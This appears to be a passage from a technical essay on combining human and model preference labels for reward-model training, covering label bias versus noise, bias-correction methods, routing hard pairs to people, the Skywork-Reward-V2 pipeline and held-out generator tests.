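As of 2026, a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent, according to Lambert. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise differs from one label to the next, so it cancels out in an average. Bias pushes every label the same way. For $n$ labels with bias $b$ and noise $s$,

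$$\text{expected squared error}=b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer that warns against crushing a slow-release tablet. Each person casts one vote, for or against, which has a standard deviation of 49 points. A model labeller that dislikes caveats gives the answer a 45% chance on average, and its estimates vary by only 5 points. The typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, is then:

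| Number of labels | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 15.5 points | 15.1 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 15.0 points |

For up to ten labels, the model is more accurate and costs at least a hundred times less. Beyond ten, people are more accurate, and no number of model labels brings the error below 15 points. The bias also reverses the preference, because a reward model trained on the model's labels would give the warning a weight of $\log(0.45/0.55)$, or −0.20, while people's votes imply +0.41.

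Votes have little bias only as a measure of what the voters themselves prefer. If most voters don't know why crushing the tablet is dangerous, they may prefer the shorter answer, and a thousand votes will give a precise estimate of that mistaken preference.

### Measuring the bias instead of diluting it

In the example, simply pooling 100 human votes with 10,000 model labels gives an estimate of 45.1%, so the human votes have almost no effect. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that such mixing doesn't generally correct the bias and may reinforce it.

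One proposal is to have the model label the human-labelled pairs as well, so that its error can be measured and corrected. Suppose people have labelled 100 pairs and the model has labelled those and another 10,000. If people prefer the answer with a warning in 60% of the 100 pairs and the model prefers it in only 45%, the model's figure is 15 points too low, and the developer can add 15 points to its figure for the other 10,000. Xia and colleagues apply this correction to the training loss in direct preference optimisation. If the human-labelled answers came from a different generator, they also reweight those answers by how likely the current generator was to write them. In tests on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, models trained with the correction came close to the performance of one trained entirely on human labels.

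The correction has a limit of its own, because the 15-point gap is itself an estimate from 100 human votes. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that if a method of this kind removes the bias completely, some noise from the human labels nearly always remains, and more model labels can't reduce it. They therefore correct only part of the bias when human labels are scarce. If $B$ is the bias and $S/n$ is the noise that $n$ human labels leave in the correction, the best share of the correction to apply is

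$$\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

In the tablet example, $B$ is 0.15, and $S$ is 0.24 if the model's labels don't help to predict individual votes. With 10 human votes, applying 48% of the correction is best. The typical error is then 10.8 points, compared with 15.5 for the full correction and 15 for no correction. The best share rises to 90% with 100 votes and 99% with 1,000.

Frankel and colleagues apply this idea at each training step, estimating the bias and noise during training. They report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels were scarce, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. A few dozen human labels can therefore be worth buying to measure a labeller's bias, even though that is far too few to train a reward model.

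However, those few dozen pairs have to be chosen carefully. If the choice between answers depends on the tablet warning in one pair in 1,000, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 90% chance of containing no such pair, and the correction will then miss any mistakes the labeller makes on such pairs.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

Lambert reports that sending a set of difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model seems to give the best balance on broad evaluations. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find the difficult pairs. A general-purpose model follows written instructions to label every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They use the reward model's scores on its training pairs to identify those the first model probably mislabelled. People relabel these pairs, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to match fully human labelling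 with much less human work.

This works best for scattered mistakes, which conflict with the pattern in the other labels. If the labeller rejects the tablet warning every time, the reward model learns to do the same, so those pairs don't look doubtful.

Disagreement between several models is a simpler signal. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three models to label pairs of grammar corrections and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 split ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. With samples this small, much of the gap could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

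Suppose those rates hold for 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are split. The models get about 840 of the split pairs wrong and about 1,810 of the unanimous ones. If people relabel every split pair correctly, they relabel 20% of the pairs and remove 32% of the errors. That is better than relabelling at random, but two thirds of the errors remain in the unanimous pairs, and those are the errors most likely to come from a shared bias. It therefore seems wise to have people relabel a random sample of the unanimous pairs too.

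Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send the cases the reward model is unsure about to a stronger model. They point out that strong judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary reward models, but cost more to run. This may well reduce errors, but it adds no human judgement, and any bias the two models share will remain.

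### Forty million pairs

The largest published attempt to combine human and model labelling is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025). They suspected that open reward models had stopped improving because their training data were narrow, machine-labelled or poorly checked. Of the 20 top-scoring open reward models on the original RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

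The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. A language model wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what users would want, and how to judge it.
2. People checked some of the pairs against a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed to see whether it worked. They could consult AI assistants, but the final judgement had to be their own.
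3. The researchers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each human-checked pair, a program looked for similar unchecked pairs. It took up to eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and fewer the more confident the reward model was in the right answer.
5. Several language models labelled these new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs in front of them as examples.

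In the second stage, models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human review. They skipped pairs whose existing label agreed with the best reward model so far, and relabelled the others using the human-checked examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the data further.

The human labels thus served mainly as a test, as examples for the model labellers and as a filter. The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of those pairs had been mislabelled.

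In an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

To see what the people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts removed. Filtering by models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the model labellers similar human-checked examples was worth 0.9 points over model labelling without them. A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

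| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The model-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Quick human judgements were hardly better than model labels. Their 0.4-point gain is smaller than the 0.6-point spread among reward models trained on the three batches of pairs before the experiment. Most of the benefit appeared only when people could look things up and run code, so it may come as much from outside facts as from human taste. The experiment can't separate the two because it didn't include model labellers with the same tools.

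These are also benchmark scores from a single round, and Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can top a benchmark and still train a policy badly. Even so, this is the most direct evidence available that human checking improves a reward model trained mostly on machine-labelled pairs.

### Prompts, answers, labels or a test

Liu and colleagues varied only the labelling, so their results can't show whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. The tablet example shows what each use of human effort could and couldn't repair:

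| Where people contribute | What it could repair | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Brings back the question about crushing tablets | No answer may contain the warning |
| Answers | Supplies the warning | The labeller may reject it |
| Labels | Corrects a labeller that rejects the warning | Has no effect if no pair contains the contrast |
| Held-out test set | Reveals the mistake, if the test includes the contrast | Repairs nothing by itself |

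Prompts are probably the easiest of these to collect, because users write them anyway, and a model can answer each one many times. The Warsaw students' questions show how much a generator can miss without them. Whole answers written by people are the hardest to justify, because they take the most work and don't resemble what the policy writes. A small edit to one of the policy's own answers avoids both problems. The pharmacist's added warning can serve as a training pair as well as a test, much like the counterfactual pairs that researchers use to correct a bias toward jargon.

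Labels are worth buying once the pairs contain the right contrasts. I would put human data into a test set first, because without one a developer can't tell which of the other three uses is needed.

### A check with an unfamiliar generator

A developer can build such a test by holding back one generator and a set of real users' prompts. The generator should come from a family that supplies none of the training answers, preferably one whose models write differently. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, for example, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. Answers from models trained on the held-back generator's output also have to stay out of the training data, because they can carry its style.

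The developer then collects four sets of pairs, one for each combination of familiar or real prompts with familiar or held-back generators, and has people label them all under the same protocol. A drop in the reward model's accuracy on real prompts suggests that the training prompts are too narrow, while a drop on the held-back generator's answers suggests that the training answers are too narrow.

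The usual model labeller should also label the pairs that people label. If the reward model agrees with the labeller but both disagree with people, the training labels are at fault, and a wider range of prompts or generators won't help. If the labeller agrees with people but the reward model doesn't, the training pairs probably don't cover a distinction that the labeller can make.

The held-back generator's answers may just be harder to judge. To check for this, the developer can train a second reward model on the same amount of data with that generator included, and compare the two models on the same test pairs.

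The test needs to be fairly large. With 1,000 pairs in each set and accuracy around 75%, the difference between two sets has a margin of error of about 4 points, small enough to detect most of the falls of 5 to 15 points that researchers have found. At a dollar a label, the 4,000 pairs would cost $4,000 with one label each, or several times that with the kind of checking that worked for Skywork. Even a test of this size would reveal almost nothing about a gap as rare as the tablet warning, so a developer who suspects one has to write test pairs for it.
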